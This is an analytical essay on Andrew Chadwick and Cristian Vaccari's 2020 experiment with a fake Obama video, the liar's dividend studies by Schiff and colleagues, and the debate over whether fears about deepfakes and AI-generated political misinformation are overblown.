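# Andrew Chadwick's deepfake findings and the debate over whether fears of synthetic media are overblown

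## The 2020 experiment on a fake Obama video

A deepfake is a video, image or audio clip made with AI that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Deepfakes are a type of synthetic media, which covers all images, audio, video and text that AI has generated or altered. The name comes from pornography, where early users of the technology put celebrities' faces into sex videos, but the debate since then has largely been about politics. One fear is that deepfakes will fool voters. Another is that people will learn that any recording might be fake and stop believing real ones too, leading to generalized distrust, a loss of trust in news or evidence as a whole. Some scholars doubt that the effects amount to much. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes their argument that fake news is a small part of what people read and watch, and that a single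 false message persuades few of them. The question is still open. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that experts watching AI-made campaign ads in the United States worry about both deception and doubt. *What's the harm?* (2026), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, reported that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the organisation checks, and asked how many of those items cause harm.

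Doubt can also help a politician who is embarrassed by a genuine recording. The politician can call it a fake, and the excuse is more plausible when everybody knows that convincing fakes exist. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) named this advantage the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*. The tactic does not require AI. Schiff and colleagues cite an American mayor, Jim Fouts, who dismissed recordings of his own derogatory remarks as "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had confirmed they were real.

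Writers on more than one side of this debate cite the same experiment, by Andrew Chadwick and Cristian Vaccari. Chadwick is professor of political communication at Loughborough University, and his research includes deception and misinformation. Vaccari was his colleague there and now holds a chair at the University of Edinburgh. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and disinformation*, showed British viewers different versions of a fake Barack Obama video. Viewers who saw a version that hid the fakery were more likely to answer "I don't know" about what Obama had said than viewers who saw a version that revealed it, but they were no more likely to believe the video. Uncertain viewers also had less trust in news on social media. Vaccari and Chadwick knew of no earlier academic research on the effects of deepfakes, and presented their study as the first evidence on whether deepfakes deceive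 people.

### Three cuts of one video

The experiment used a public service announcement that BuzzFeed released in April 2018 with the actor and director Jordan Peele. At first a synthetic Obama speaks alone to the camera, in what looks like the Oval Office, and calls Donald Trump "a total and complete dipshit". Then the screen splits to show Peele next to him, moving his lips in time. The voice is Peele's impression throughout. Peele's production company made the clip with Adobe After Effects and a face-swapping program called FakeApp, according to ACMI's *Jordan Peele's fake news PSA with Barack Obama*. BuzzFeed said the rendering took 56 hours, according to Bustle. Millions of people watched the video on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter.

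Vaccari and Chadwick had a precedent in mind when they edited the BuzzFeed video. In April 2018, a video spread on WhatsApp in India that seemed to show two men on a motorbike snatching a child from the street. It came from a Pakistani child safety campaign, but someone had cut the ending, in which one of the men holds up a sign telling parents to look after their children. Eight weeks of mob violence followed, and at least nine innocent people died. The BuzzFeed video also contained a deception followed by a reveal, so the researchers could make it deceptive by cutting the reveal.

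Their 2,005 respondents came from an online panel of the polling company Opinium and resembled the adult population of the United Kingdom in gender, age and education. Everyone first answered 29 questions about their background, politics and media habits, including how far they trusted news on social media. The video came at the end of this survey, embedded as a realistic YouTube clip, as Chadwick (2020), in *New article*, describes it. Respondents could replay it once. Which version they saw was a matter of chance:

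- 653 people saw a four-second clip with the insult and nothing else, much like the fragments that circulate on social media.
- 683 people saw the first 26 seconds, which end with the insult and before the reveal. The researchers wanted to know whether a longer look at the fake would make it feel more familiar and therefore more believable. This cut does contain a hint, because the synthetic Obama opens by remarking that enemies can make anyone appear to say anything.
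- 669 people saw the whole video, 70 seconds long, with the reveal and a closing warning about deepfakes. This is the educational video.

Random assignment made the three groups alike, on average, before they watched the video. The researchers confirmed that the groups matched on demographics, political attitudes, media use and prior trust. Any difference in their answers afterwards that was too large to be chance must then have come from which cut they watched.

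After showing the clip, Vaccari and Chadwick asked participants, "Did Barack Obama ever call Donald Trump a 'dipshit'?" Participants could answer yes, no or "I don't know". The researchers chose the least believable line in the video as a hard test of whether a deepfake can plant a false belief. They included "ever" so that people would report what they believed about Obama and not only recall what they had just heard. They counted "yes" as deception and "I don't know" as uncertainty.

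Survey researchers often discard "don't know" answers as missing data, so Vaccari and Chadwick had to justify using them to measure uncertainty. They drew on the political scientist Adam Berinsky, who had argued that such answers carry meaning. On a matter of opinion, "don't know" may signal ambivalence, which more information only makes worse. On a matter of fact, it more likely signals that a person lacks the information to decide. It is also easy to say, which is an advantage over asking people outright whether a video has confused them.

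### Belief and uncertainty

Vaccari and Chadwick expected the deceptive cuts to raise both false belief and uncertainty. Only uncertainty rose.

| Version | Viewers | "Yes" (deceived) | "Don't know" (uncertain) | "No" | Average trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, 4 seconds | 653 | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| Deceptive, 26 seconds | 683 | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% | 0.711 |
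| Educational video | 669 | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% | 0.707 |

The educational video, which shows Peele doing the voice, had the highest share of viewers who answered "yes", Obama had really used the insult. The four-second clip had the lowest, although the deceptive clips would be expected to mislead more people. Neither deceptive clip differed significantly from the educational video (p = 0.311 for the short one and 0.807 for the longer). The estimates are imprecise, however. By a rough calculation from the published percentages, each gap has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so the short clip could have deceived two points more viewers than the educational video, and the longer clip three or four, without the experiment detecting it.

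The gaps in "don't know" responses are 7.6 and 9.4 points, and both remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two deceptive clips did not differ significantly. The longer one did not convince significantly more people, nor did the hint at the start lead significantly more of them to recognize the fake.

Many people in every group got the question wrong or could not answer it. Even among those who watched the full explanation, 44 percent did not answer "no". The 16 percent overall who said "yes" should not be read as the people the deepfake deceived, because the experiment did not measure how many Britons would have said "yes" without seeing any video.

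### From uncertainty to trust

Finally, the researchers asked respondents how much they trusted the political news and information they saw on social media. The options were "a great deal", "somewhat", "a little" and "not at all", and the researchers excluded the 6.5 percent who answered "I don't know". They predicted an indirect effect, in which the deepfake would increase uncertainty and that uncertainty would lower trust.

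Estimating it took two steps. Vaccari and Chadwick pooled the two deceptive groups and compared them with the viewers of the educational video. The first step was the effect of a deceptive clip on uncertainty. It came to 0.085, which is simply the gap in the table: about 36 percent uncertain against 27.5 percent. The second step compared the trust of uncertain people with that of people who had answered yes or no, adjusting for the cut they had watched and for the trust they had reported beforehand. Uncertain people scored 0.175 lower. The indirect effect is the product of the two:

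0.085 × (−0.175) ≈ −0.015

The reported averages fit a scale from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "a great deal", with one point between neighbouring answers. If 1,000 people watched a deceptive clip instead of the educational video, about 85 more of them would end up uncertain. Each of those 85 would be, on average, 0.175 points less trusting, for a total drop of about 15 points, or 0.015 per person. The total would be the same if 15 people moved down one answer, say from "somewhat" to "a little", and the other 985 didn't change. The researchers recalculated the estimate on 5,000 random resamples of their data and got a 95 percent interval of −0.026 to −0.007, which excludes zero.

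That is only one path, however. The same model includes a direct effect, meaning any influence of the clip on trust that does not pass through uncertainty, and it came out at 0.005, far from significant (p = 0.887). Adding the two paths gives the total effect of seeing a deceptive clip:

−0.015 + 0.005 = −0.010

The paper's regression results do not include this total. The closest figures are in an endnote, which gives the average trust in each group after the video (the last column of the table). The averages are almost the same, with trust slightly higher after the 26-second deepfake than after the educational video. A test found no statistically significant difference among the three groups (p = 0.627).

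Viewers of the deceptive clips did not, as a group, report detectably less trust than viewers of the educational video, although the article states that trust "decreases as a result of watching deceptive deepfakes" through increased uncertainty. The lack of a detectable difference does not refute this indirect effect. As Vaccari and Chadwick point out, statisticians accept that a mediated effect can exist without a visible overall difference, and this one is so small that the experiment had little chance of showing it in the averages. Based on the published standard error for the direct effect, reliably detecting a drop of 0.015 in average trust would take a sample roughly forty times as large. The data are compatible with a slight fall in average trust, no change or a slight rise.

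The second step has a deeper problem. The experiment randomly assigned people to clips, but not to uncertainty. Some people who watched the four-second clip felt sure and others did not, and the two groups may differ in ways that also affect their trust. A wary person might be unsure about the Obama question and also give social media a low trust rating, without the uncertainty causing the low rating. The comparison group also combines people who correctly said "no" with people who wrongly said "yes". If those who wrongly said "yes" are also more trusting, they would widen the gap in trust between the comparison group and the uncertain group.

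Vaccari and Chadwick adjusted for earlier trust in social media and found practically no correlation between it and uncertainty. This rules out the most obvious rival explanation, that people who already distrusted social media were more likely to answer "don't know". Other explanations, such as general caution or a lack of interest in politics, remain possible because the model adjusts for nothing else.

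Vaccari and Chadwick also knew that analysing an experiment through something measured after the treatment can bias the result, as Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres had shown in 2018. In an endnote, they cite an exception for treatments that change the middle variable but not the outcome, and offer the flat trust averages as proof that theirs is such a case. This defence is awkward because the method requires the clips to affect trust only through uncertainty, and flat averages are weak evidence of that. They are also the plainest sign in the paper that trust did not detectably change. Random assignment therefore supports the link from the clips to uncertainty, but the link from uncertainty to distrust rests on a correlation with one important adjustment.

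### What the design leaves open

The experiment had no control group of respondents who watched an unrelated video or none at all. Every result compares a deepfake without the reveal to the same deepfake with it. The 8.5-point gap in uncertainty could mean that the deceptive clips confused people, or equally that the clips had no effect and the reveal cleared up doubts people would have had anyway about what Obama may have said. Vaccari and Chadwick themselves also describe the result in reverse, reporting that the educational video indirectly raised trust, relative to the deceptive clips, by lowering uncertainty. The coefficient is the same with its sign reversed.

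The result on deception can also be read in two ways. The other two groups were no more deceived than viewers of the educational video, which may be good news about deepfakes. But it could also be bad news about corrections, if the fake misled some viewers in all three groups and the reveal failed to put them right. Vaccari and Chadwick lean towards this second reading when they compare their result with earlier research on the limited effects of fact-checking. The experiment had no group that saw no deepfake, so its data cannot show which reading is right.

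Besides containing the reveal, the educational video is much longer than the deceptive clips and ends with advice. Bustle quotes the synthetic Obama telling viewers to be "more vigilant with what we trust from the Internet" and to rely on trusted news sources. A viewer who followed this advice might well report less trust in news on social media. If so, the educational video lowered the comparison group's trust, and the experiment could have missed some harm from the deceptive clips.

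The clip shows Obama, who is known for his composure, appearing to insult a sitting president in slang. Vaccari and Chadwick concede that a subtler line might have sounded more credible, and that the hint at the start of the 26-second cut may have put viewers on their guard. Either would make the experiment more likely to miss a real effect on belief. The experiment tested one fake, built with the tools of 2018, on people who saw it once or twice in a survey, without friends sharing it or competing messages around it. About 4 percent said they had seen the video before. The result may still be right for that clip, but it is weak evidence for a general claim that deepfakes do not deceive.

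The word "ever" causes a separate problem, because a respondent could be certain that the video was fake and still not know whether Obama had once used the insult about Trump in private. Vaccari and Chadwick acknowledge that this may have inflated the "don't know" answers, but argue that it would have done so equally in all three groups, leaving the differences between them intact. That is mostly reasonable, but the script complicates it. Right after the insult, in a passage that only the educational video contains, the synthetic Obama says he would never say such things, "at least not in a public address", which implies that he might say them elsewhere. Some people in that group may therefore have answered "yes" or "don't know" even though they understood that the video was fake. In that case the experiment would understate how much the deceptive clips raised both uncertainty and false belief.

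Finally, the trust question covered only news on social media, and it treated all platforms as one. The paper doesn't report results for trust in television, newspapers, political institutions or video evidence in general, so its wider remarks about cynicism and democracy are inferences from a narrower measure. The authors' plain-language summary, written for the Washington Post in May 2020, describes the results only in terms of news on social media. Good Authority now carries that summary under a headline about deceptive videos that erode trust "in all news media". Chadwick complained on his website that the Post's editors had changed the headline just before publication without asking, and that the new one "somewhat misrepresents our findings". He advised readers to ignore it and read the article.

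## 2020 to 2022: From uncertain viewers to warnings of general distrust

The Washington Post's editors wrote the headline, but Vaccari and Chadwick gave the warning about public life in the article itself, which Good Authority republished. They wrote that the biggest threat deepfakes pose to democracy "may not be direct but indirect". They described an "attitudinal spiral", in which fabricated content on social media makes people uncertain, uncertainty makes them distrustful, and distrust makes them cynical. Cynical people then take less care over the quality of what they share, so more bad content circulates.

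The experiment covered only the first half of this spiral. Vaccari and Chadwick measured uncertainty and trust after the video, but not cynicism or what people went on to share. For the later steps, they drew on other research showing that people cooperate less where trust is low, especially in situations of high conflict. They reasoned that social media users who distrust the news there may therefore feel less responsible for what they pass on. Some may decide that "anything goes" online, while others may give up on the news altogether to escape the stress of not knowing what is true. These are plausible guesses, but a person who distrusts online news might also share less of it.

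Vaccari and Chadwick feared that illiberal politicians would promise to restore "order" and "certainty" by restricting free speech, and that dishonest ones would deflect accusations by claiming that nothing can be proved. They quoted the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who described in a 1974 interview what happens when everybody always lies to you: "A people that no longer can believe anything cannot make up its own mind." Watching a four-second clip in an online survey is very different from being lied to constantly, but Vaccari and Chadwick supposed that the effects add up as people meet one contradictory or disorienting message after another. Their experiment could not check this, because each person watched a single clip.

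Vaccari and Chadwick also conceded that lower trust might lead to skepticism instead of cynicism. A skeptic asks where news comes from but still accepts it if it is accurate, while a cynic dismisses accurate news too. They thought skepticism was much less of a problem for democracy, and possibly a sign of a healthy one. Their trust question cannot distinguish the two, because a respondent who moved from "somewhat" to "a little" might have become more skeptical or more cynical. To tell which, researchers would have to show people true items as well as false ones and see whether belief in the true ones also fell.

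The concession does not appear in the abstract, where Vaccari and Chadwick concluded that deepfakes "may contribute toward generalized indeterminacy and cynicism". The Post's headline, "These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media", dropped the "may" and extended the result well beyond social media. Chadwick told readers to ignore the headline but said the body of the article was accurate. The body reports the results in terms of social media. However, Vaccari and Chadwick also wrote there that deepfakes "might contribute to skepticism and distrust of news sources", without limiting this to social media. The headline therefore misstated their findings, though it was close to the broader effect they feared.

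### How the finding met the liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron had already warned about general doubt in *Deep Fakes*, and had paid more attention to who gains from it. They wrote that some of the most dangerous lies are denials. Someone facing a true accusation could fake a video that seems to contradict it, though experts might expose the forgery. If the public knows about deepfakes, the accused could instead call the genuine evidence a deepfake, without forging anything. Chesney and Citron concluded that the liar's dividend therefore grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger.

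The 2020 experiment did not test Chesney and Citron's prediction about how viewers who had seen a deepfake exposed would judge the next genuine recording of a politician, because no participant saw one. The educational video left viewers less uncertain than the deceptive clips did, but Vaccari and Chadwick asked about the same fake that the video had just exposed.

Reviewers soon began to cite the two ideas together. In a review of how misinformation spreads, the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, explained the liar's dividend and then used the word "similarly" to introduce Vaccari and Chadwick's result, that deepfakes more often leave people unsure than fool them. The Council summarised the result fairly, but it likened a prediction about politicians to a measurement of survey answers. It was otherwise cautious, warning that overstating the problem of misinformation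 could itself undermine people's faith in news outlets, public health authorities and government statisticians.

Other writers also linked distrust to the liar's dividend, but differed on which contributes to the other. According to *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)*, deepfakes contribute to a decay of trust, which "in turn enables" the liar's dividend. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* instead states that people may come to trust all online videos less, "including authentic content", and that false denials may make this worse. Both could be true, in which case distrust and false denials would reinforce each other.

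A UK Government research paper went furthest beyond the data, stating that people who know about deepfakes can become confused and unsure, and can lose trust in institutions, above all the media and government. It cited Vaccari and Chadwick and a 2024 study by Weikmann and colleagues as evidence. Vaccari and Chadwick's results do not support that statement, because they varied which clip people watched, not whether people knew about deepfakes, and they asked about trust in news on social media, not in government. The group that received the most information about deepfakes was also the least uncertain. The government paper also found no clear evidence that deepfakes seriously threaten the integrity of elections, so it played down direct deception while treating general distrust as established.

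These texts run together three claims that have very different support in the 2020 study:

- **Deceptive deepfakes leave viewers uncertain.** Vaccari and Chadwick measured this with random assignment, though only in comparison with a video that revealed the fake.
- **Uncertain viewers trust news on social media less.** They measured this too, but as an association, which may have other causes.
- **Politicians profit by denying real evidence.** They suggested this in their conclusion and did not test it. Their survey contained no authentic recording and no politician's denial.

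The claim about politicians also requires more than uncertainty, because voters have to doubt a genuine recording and think better of the politician as a result. A viewer who is unsure whether Obama insulted Trump may not think better of Obama.

### Testing whether denial pays

Schiff and colleagues tested the claim about politicians in a 2022 preprint, the final version of which the American Political Science Review printed in 2025. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each respondent learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some respondents then saw no reaction from the politician, while others saw a false claim, written by the researchers, that the report was misinformation. One version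 of the claim stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents and rallied supporters. Respondents then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four ratings into an index.

In two of the experiments, some people watched a clip of the remark and others read a transcript. The table shows how much each false claim raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Schiff and colleagues cite a convention that treats 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

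| False claim | Text, February 2021 | Video, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to know what is true | 0.19 | Not significant | 0.24 | Not significant |
| Opponents are to blame | 0.15 | Not significant | 0.21 | 0.14 |

False denials reduced opposition to the politician when the scandal was reported in text. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32 and 34 percent of those who saw a false denial. Schiff and colleagues had expected the appeal against opponents to work mainly on voters from the politician's own party, but it also raised support among voters of the other party, by 0.17 standard deviations.

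Against video, only one of the four tests showed a gain. Schiff and colleagues suggested several explanations for the exception. By the second experiment, in November 2022, only 8 percent of respondents had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in the first. The second experiment also used a different survey panel and took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger. The data cannot show which of these mattered. Greater awareness would fit Chesney and Citron's prediction, but the claim closest to their idea and to the uncertainty finding, that it is hard to know what is true, produced no gain against video in either experiment.

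This does not quite show that video is harder to deny convincingly than text, because the groups differed in both the evidence and the denial. In the video groups, the politician claimed that the clip was a deepfake, which implies that someone went to the trouble of making one. In the text groups, the politician only called the story false and misleading. People may have found the deepfake claim less plausible in itself, whatever they thought of video as evidence.

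Another of the experiments, with 2,996 people and text reports only, compared alleging misinformation with older ways of handling a scandal. Alleging misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations compared with an apology. Its advantage over a plain denial that did not mention misinformation was 0.06 and not statistically significant. The experiment therefore did not clearly show that awareness of fakes gives liars an extra advantage, as Chesney and Citron had argued. Schiff and colleagues noted that plain denials might also have become more effective in an age of fake news, but they had no earlier data for comparison.

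They also expected false claims of misinformation to reduce trust in the media, but found no significant effect in the four experiments that compared these claims with silence. Only 23 to 33 percent of people in the comparison groups trusted the media, so trust may have had little room to fall. Repeated denials might reduce trust even though a single one did not. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right. A politician can therefore gain from a false denial without any detectable fall in trust in the media as a whole, so evidence for the liar's dividend is not evidence of generalized distrust.

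It is less clear why the denials worked. Three of the experiments found no significant change in whether people believed the scandal. In the last, which used a more precise question, whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44 percent to about 35 percent. Some respondents may have doubted the report, and others may have admired the politician for fighting back.

The experiments probably overstate how well denial works, since respondents saw the politician's answer almost immediately after the scandal. In real life, the answer may come days later, and fact-checkers may reply to it. When Schiff and colleagues added a fact-check in one experiment, it removed the gain in support, although that gain was only 0.08. On the other hand, they chose politicians who had left office, for ethical reasons, and people may rally more strongly around a current leader. The scandals were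 all offensive remarks, so the results may not apply to a recording of a bribe.

### Chadwick's wider account of deception

By May 2022 Chadwick had widened his subject from deepfakes to deception in general. In *Breaking Democracy*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London, Chadwick (2022) defined deception as occurring when "an identifiable entity's intention to mislead results in attitudinal or behavioural outcomes" that match the intention. By this definition, a lie that nobody believes is not deception, and the existence of disinformation does not prove that anyone has fallen for it. He stressed that researchers cannot infer from a message's content alone how people received it.

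Under this definition, the meaning of the 2020 result depends on what a deepfake's maker wants. The deceptive clips did no better than the educational video at convincing viewers that Obama had insulted Trump, but they produced more "don't know" answers, which is the intended outcome if the aim is to confuse people. Vaccari and Chadwick had described confusion as a goal of Russian propaganda.

Chadwick did not always hold his examples to this standard. He described how 31 million American Facebook users shared posts from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts around the 2016 election, and treated the shares as successful deception. The posts hid who had written them, but people may have shared a divisive post because they already agreed with it. The number of shares does not measure how many people changed their minds.

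Chadwick divided the harm deception does to democracy into direct and indirect effects. Among the direct effects, deception empowers those who benefit from it, damages the interests of the people it misleads and weakens the social trust that citizens need to act together. It can distort public opinion and policy preferences and deepen political hostility. It also spreads, because politicians who see others gain from it may decide it is "what it takes" to win.

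Chadwick's account of the indirect effects largely repeats the 2020 argument, including the quotation from Arendt. People stop expecting claims to come with evidence, lose trust in public institutions and find it harder to tell truth from falsehood. Some withdraw into private life, as dissidents in Eastern Europe observed during the Cold War. Illiberal leaders can then promise order, or mislead freely "because they can claim so little can be trusted". This is close to the liar's dividend, though Chadwick did not use the term. The published text does not mention deepfakes, and his main example was Donald Trump's false claim that voting fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election.

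In 2020, Vaccari and Chadwick presented skepticism and cynicism as alternative outcomes of lower trust, and left it to future research to determine which occurs. In his lecture slides, Chadwick presented them as stages of a decline: "Healthy skepticism turns to cynicism and apathy". He offered no evidence that skepticism leads to cynicism.

He did, however, think that alarm about deception could also cause distrust. He argued that news coverage of Russian disinformation had probably reached more people than the disinformation had deceived, and that the coverage could leave them believing that elections cannot be trusted because someone is manipulating the voters. To avoid "moral panics", he advised focusing on reducing deception, not just on the existence of poor-quality information.

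## 2023 to 2024: The case that the fears are overblown, and where Chadwick saw the threat

Chadwick warned against "moral panics" in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. ChatGPT brought generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, to a mass public, and alarming predictions followed. Felix Simon, who studies AI and news, and Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, cognitive scientists who work on misinformation and trust, collected some of these predictions in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), including a warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". They argued that the fears were overblown. Like Chadwick, they spoke of moral panics, and they saw this one as the latest of many about new technologies. They are among the skeptics, researchers who think that fears about AI and misinformation are exaggerated.

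### Why more and better fakes might change little

Simon and colleagues first addressed the concern that AI will increase the quantity of misinformation. AI makes misinformation cheap to produce, but it was already cheap, and most of it goes unnoticed. They argued that demand limits its spread. The average internet user consumes very little misinformation, while a small, very active group consumes most of it. People in this group tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans, and they already find plenty of false stories that suit them. A larger supply would matter only if some of their demand were unmet. Attention is also finite, so AI cannot increase how much people see.

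Better fakes face the same obstacle. Photoshop has long let people make convincing false images, but many who spread misinformation don't bother, perhaps because a polished fake would be less accessible or seem less authentic. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. AI could also make reliable journalism more appealing, and people consume so much more of it that even a small improvement would have a large effect. To tip the balance towards misinformation, its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news. For someone who reads 50 reliable stories for every false one, a 2 percent increase in the appeal of reliable news adds one reliable story, while misinformation would have to become twice as appealing to add one false story.

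In this calculation, any reliable story can offset any false one. That may be reasonable for what people read over a year, but a fake that appears the night before a vote could do damage before anyone exposes it.

Simon and colleagues argue that personalization also adds little. A language model can write a different message for each voter, but someone still has to get it to that voter, and generative AI doesn't make that cheaper. Research on political ads tailored to people's personalities had produced mixed results, with small effects at best. The models of 2023 also had no direct information about the people they were meant to persuade, though this point depends more than the rest of the argument on the technology staying the same.

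They gave the liar's dividend only a paragraph. They accepted limited evidence that false denials can help politicians, citing the preprint by Schiff and colleagues, but argued that the tactic does not depend on AI. Donald Trump had questioned whether the "Access Hollywood" tape, a recording of his own lewd remarks about women, was authentic. They thought a denial works mainly because of partisanship or existing trust in the person making it. The experiments by Schiff and colleagues support this only in part. False claims of misinformation were not clearly more effective than a plain denial, which fits the skeptics' argument, but the false claims also won over some voters from the opposing party.

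Simon and colleagues acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that they could not rule out greater harm elsewhere. They set aside chatbots' accidental mistakes, and dismissed as speculation the idea that chatbots might befriend people to misinform them. They did not oppose regulation. They wrote that if misinformation is rare in rich democracies, it is thanks to journalists, fact-checkers and other professionals, whose institutions need strengthening.

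The kidnapping video that set off mob violence in India was made without AI, which supports the skeptics' view that crude methods are enough. But the deaths it led to were outside the wealthy democracies that supply most of the skeptics' evidence, which shows why that limit in the evidence matters.

### Who among the skeptics cites the 2020 study

Vaccari and Chadwick found that the deceptive clips fooled no more people than the educational video did. This result would have helped the skeptics' case, but Simon and colleagues did not cite the study. Simon and Altay (2025) did not cite it either in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a longer paper with a section on whether AI makes people doubt what is real.

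Instead, they relied on evidence about what circulates. One source, Brennen, Simon and Nielsen's *Beyond (Mis)Representation* (2021), examined 96 pieces of COVID-19 misinformation containing images or video, all from the first three months of 2020, when Vaccari and Chadwick's article also appeared. None contained a deepfake. People had manipulated a few of the visuals with simple tools, but most of those offered as evidence for false claims were genuine pictures with the wrong label.

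The two sets of findings are compatible because deepfakes can be rare and still confuse the people who see them. The researchers showed a fake to everyone in the 2020 experiment. If one adult in twenty saw a similar clip during an election campaign, and the 8.5-point gap in uncertainty is taken at face value, the clip would leave about 0.4 percent of all adults newly uncertain. If the skeptics are right that few people see deepfakes, they can therefore answer the uncertainty finding as well as the fear of deception. They have a weaker answer to doubt among people who have only heard about deepfakes. Simon and colleagues recognized this risk but blamed it on the alarm, writing that excessive warnings could reduce trust in accurate news.

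One allied skeptic, the philosopher Habgood-Coote, does cite the 2020 study. In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), he criticised what he called the "Epistemic Apocalypse narrative", which consists of three claims: that deepfakes will have terrible effects on how people gain knowledge, that they are historically unprecedented, and that the solutions are technological. He traced it to a series of popular articles that "were followed by research by legal scholars", media researchers and philosophers, and he listed Vaccari and Chadwick among the media researchers. He did not mention there that they had found no additional deception, which is the half of their result that counts against the alarm.

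The label fits Vaccari and Chadwick only partly. They called deepfakes "a new and unique form" of visual disinformation and warned of serious damage. But they doubted that automated detection would keep up, and wrote that much would depend on journalists, platforms, policymakers and the norms of ordinary users. Habgood-Coote's position is similar. He argued that people can rely on recordings because social norms govern how others make and share them, and that deepfakes are a problem of enforcing those norms.

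### The government roundtable of March 2024

*Deepfakes and media literacy* (2025), the UK Government Office for Science paper that cited the 2020 study for a loss of trust in institutions, is the published notes of a single roundtable. The office held it on 22 March 2024 to discuss whether deepfakes affect voting and whether media literacy would help. Chadwick was one of 14 people listed as attending, and the notes give the participants' combined views.

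On elections, the participants' views were close to those of the skeptics. They saw no clear evidence that deepfakes were prevalent in the UK, though they noted that deepfakes are hard to monitor. They also saw no clear evidence that deepfakes threatened elections more than material that mixes true and false information. They found no clear evidence that misinformation significantly changes how people vote, but explained that causes are difficult to establish from the available data.

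They were more confident about distrust, which they attributed to "public awareness of deepfakes". Part of their evidence was the 2020 study, but that study did not vary awareness, and it found the least uncertainty among viewers who learned about the fakery. It gives no evidence that learning about the fakery lowered trust, though it cannot rule this out because every group saw a video.

Other research comes closer to supporting the claim. Vaccari and Chadwick had cited a 2018 study by Van Duyn and Collier, in which people who saw elites' tweets about fake news came to trust the news less. The roundtable notes also cite a study by Nisbet and colleagues, in which people who thought misinformation had swayed others more than themselves were much less satisfied with democracy. Both studies concern false information in general, so they make it plausible that talk about deepfakes has a similar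 effect, but they don't show that it does.

The participants also recommended media literacy to increase awareness of AI-generated disinformation, which fits poorly with their warning about awareness. Alarming headlines and practical lessons may have opposite effects, but the notes do not distinguish between them. The notes also do not record who made which point, so it is unclear from them whether Chadwick agreed with this use of his study. Chadwick's publication list, *Recent and Forthcoming*, includes the notes.

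### Against doom and "Nothing to see here"

Chadwick gave his own view in a Times Higher Education article that December, after a year in which more than 40 countries had held elections. His co-author was Nick Jennings, Loughborough's vice-chancellor and a former UK chief scientific adviser for national security. In *New Op-Ed*, on his website, Chadwick (2024) explained that they wanted to "dial down" the hype about AI and disinformation, and the fatalism that comes with it.

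Jennings and Chadwick (2024), in *Universities must lend their weight to combating AI disinformation*, agreed with the skeptics that the predicted deepfake crisis had not arrived in the British general election of July 2024. But they thought the "Nothing to see here" reaction was as unhelpful as the doom-mongering, because journalists were uncovering serious cases at the same time. Few of these cases involved deepfake videos, and they concluded that AI-generated text, still images and audio "could actually prove more consequential".

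Their main example of text was a Kremlin-backed network of fake news sites that targeted the British, French and American campaigns. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism exposed it two days after the British vote. Some of the sites used AI to copy, translate and rewrite mainstream media articles with a political slant for particular audiences. In the final weekend before the vote, Australia's ABC News found a foreign campaign on Facebook that used still images, including AI pictures of asylum seekers massing on the British coast. Some of the posts were unlabelled paid advertisements. Meta, Facebook's owner, removed the material. The government reportedly set up an investigation, but polling day had arrived by then. For audio, they pointed to fake recordings of Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, and Wes Streeting, later health secretary, and to a call in a synthetic version of Joe Biden's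 voice before the New Hampshire primary.

These examples show that people made and distributed the material, but not that voters believed it. Jennings and Chadwick reported that automated accounts on X had spread divisive posts viewed 150 million times, which measures reach. In 2022 Chadwick insisted that deception occurs only when a message has the effect its maker intended, and by that standard the article does not establish how much deception took place.

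An image may also do harm without deceiving anyone. Jennings and Chadwick observed that most of the AI pictures in the American campaign were instantly recognisable as artificial but could still stir strong emotions. Anstead and Cammaerts (2025), of the London School of Economics, made a similar argument in *Seeing is believing?* about a picture of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, in a rainbow hijab. Hardly anyone would take it for a photograph, but people who share its maker's politics would clearly understand its message about race and sexuality. The 2020 experiment does not bear on such pictures, because it measured whether viewers believed or doubted a particular statement.

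The article also treats awareness as a protection. Jennings and Chadwick praised a television documentary that had highlighted deepfakes during the campaign and wrote, without citing evidence, that "We're not as susceptible as we once were". Nine months earlier, the roundtable had linked such awareness to distrust. The 2020 data fit the article's view slightly better, since learning about the fakery was associated with less uncertainty, though not with less deception. The article does not mention the uncertainty finding, the liar's dividend or a general loss of trust, but it is a short opinion piece, so the omission does not mean that Chadwick had abandoned his earlier warnings.

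Jennings and Chadwick attributed the lack of deepfake videos partly to the difficulty of making them, "for now at least". The following year, a deepfake video in Ireland's presidential election showed the candidate Catherine Connolly falsely announcing that she was withdrawing and that the election was off, according to Ball (2026) in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*. Connolly still won, but the head of Britain's Electoral Commission expects that a similar video in a British election would move many votes. The Commission is developing a system to alert candidates to significant deepfakes within three hours. Mortimer (2026) reported in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that the government has decided against banning such deepfakes because there is no reliable way to tell what is real.

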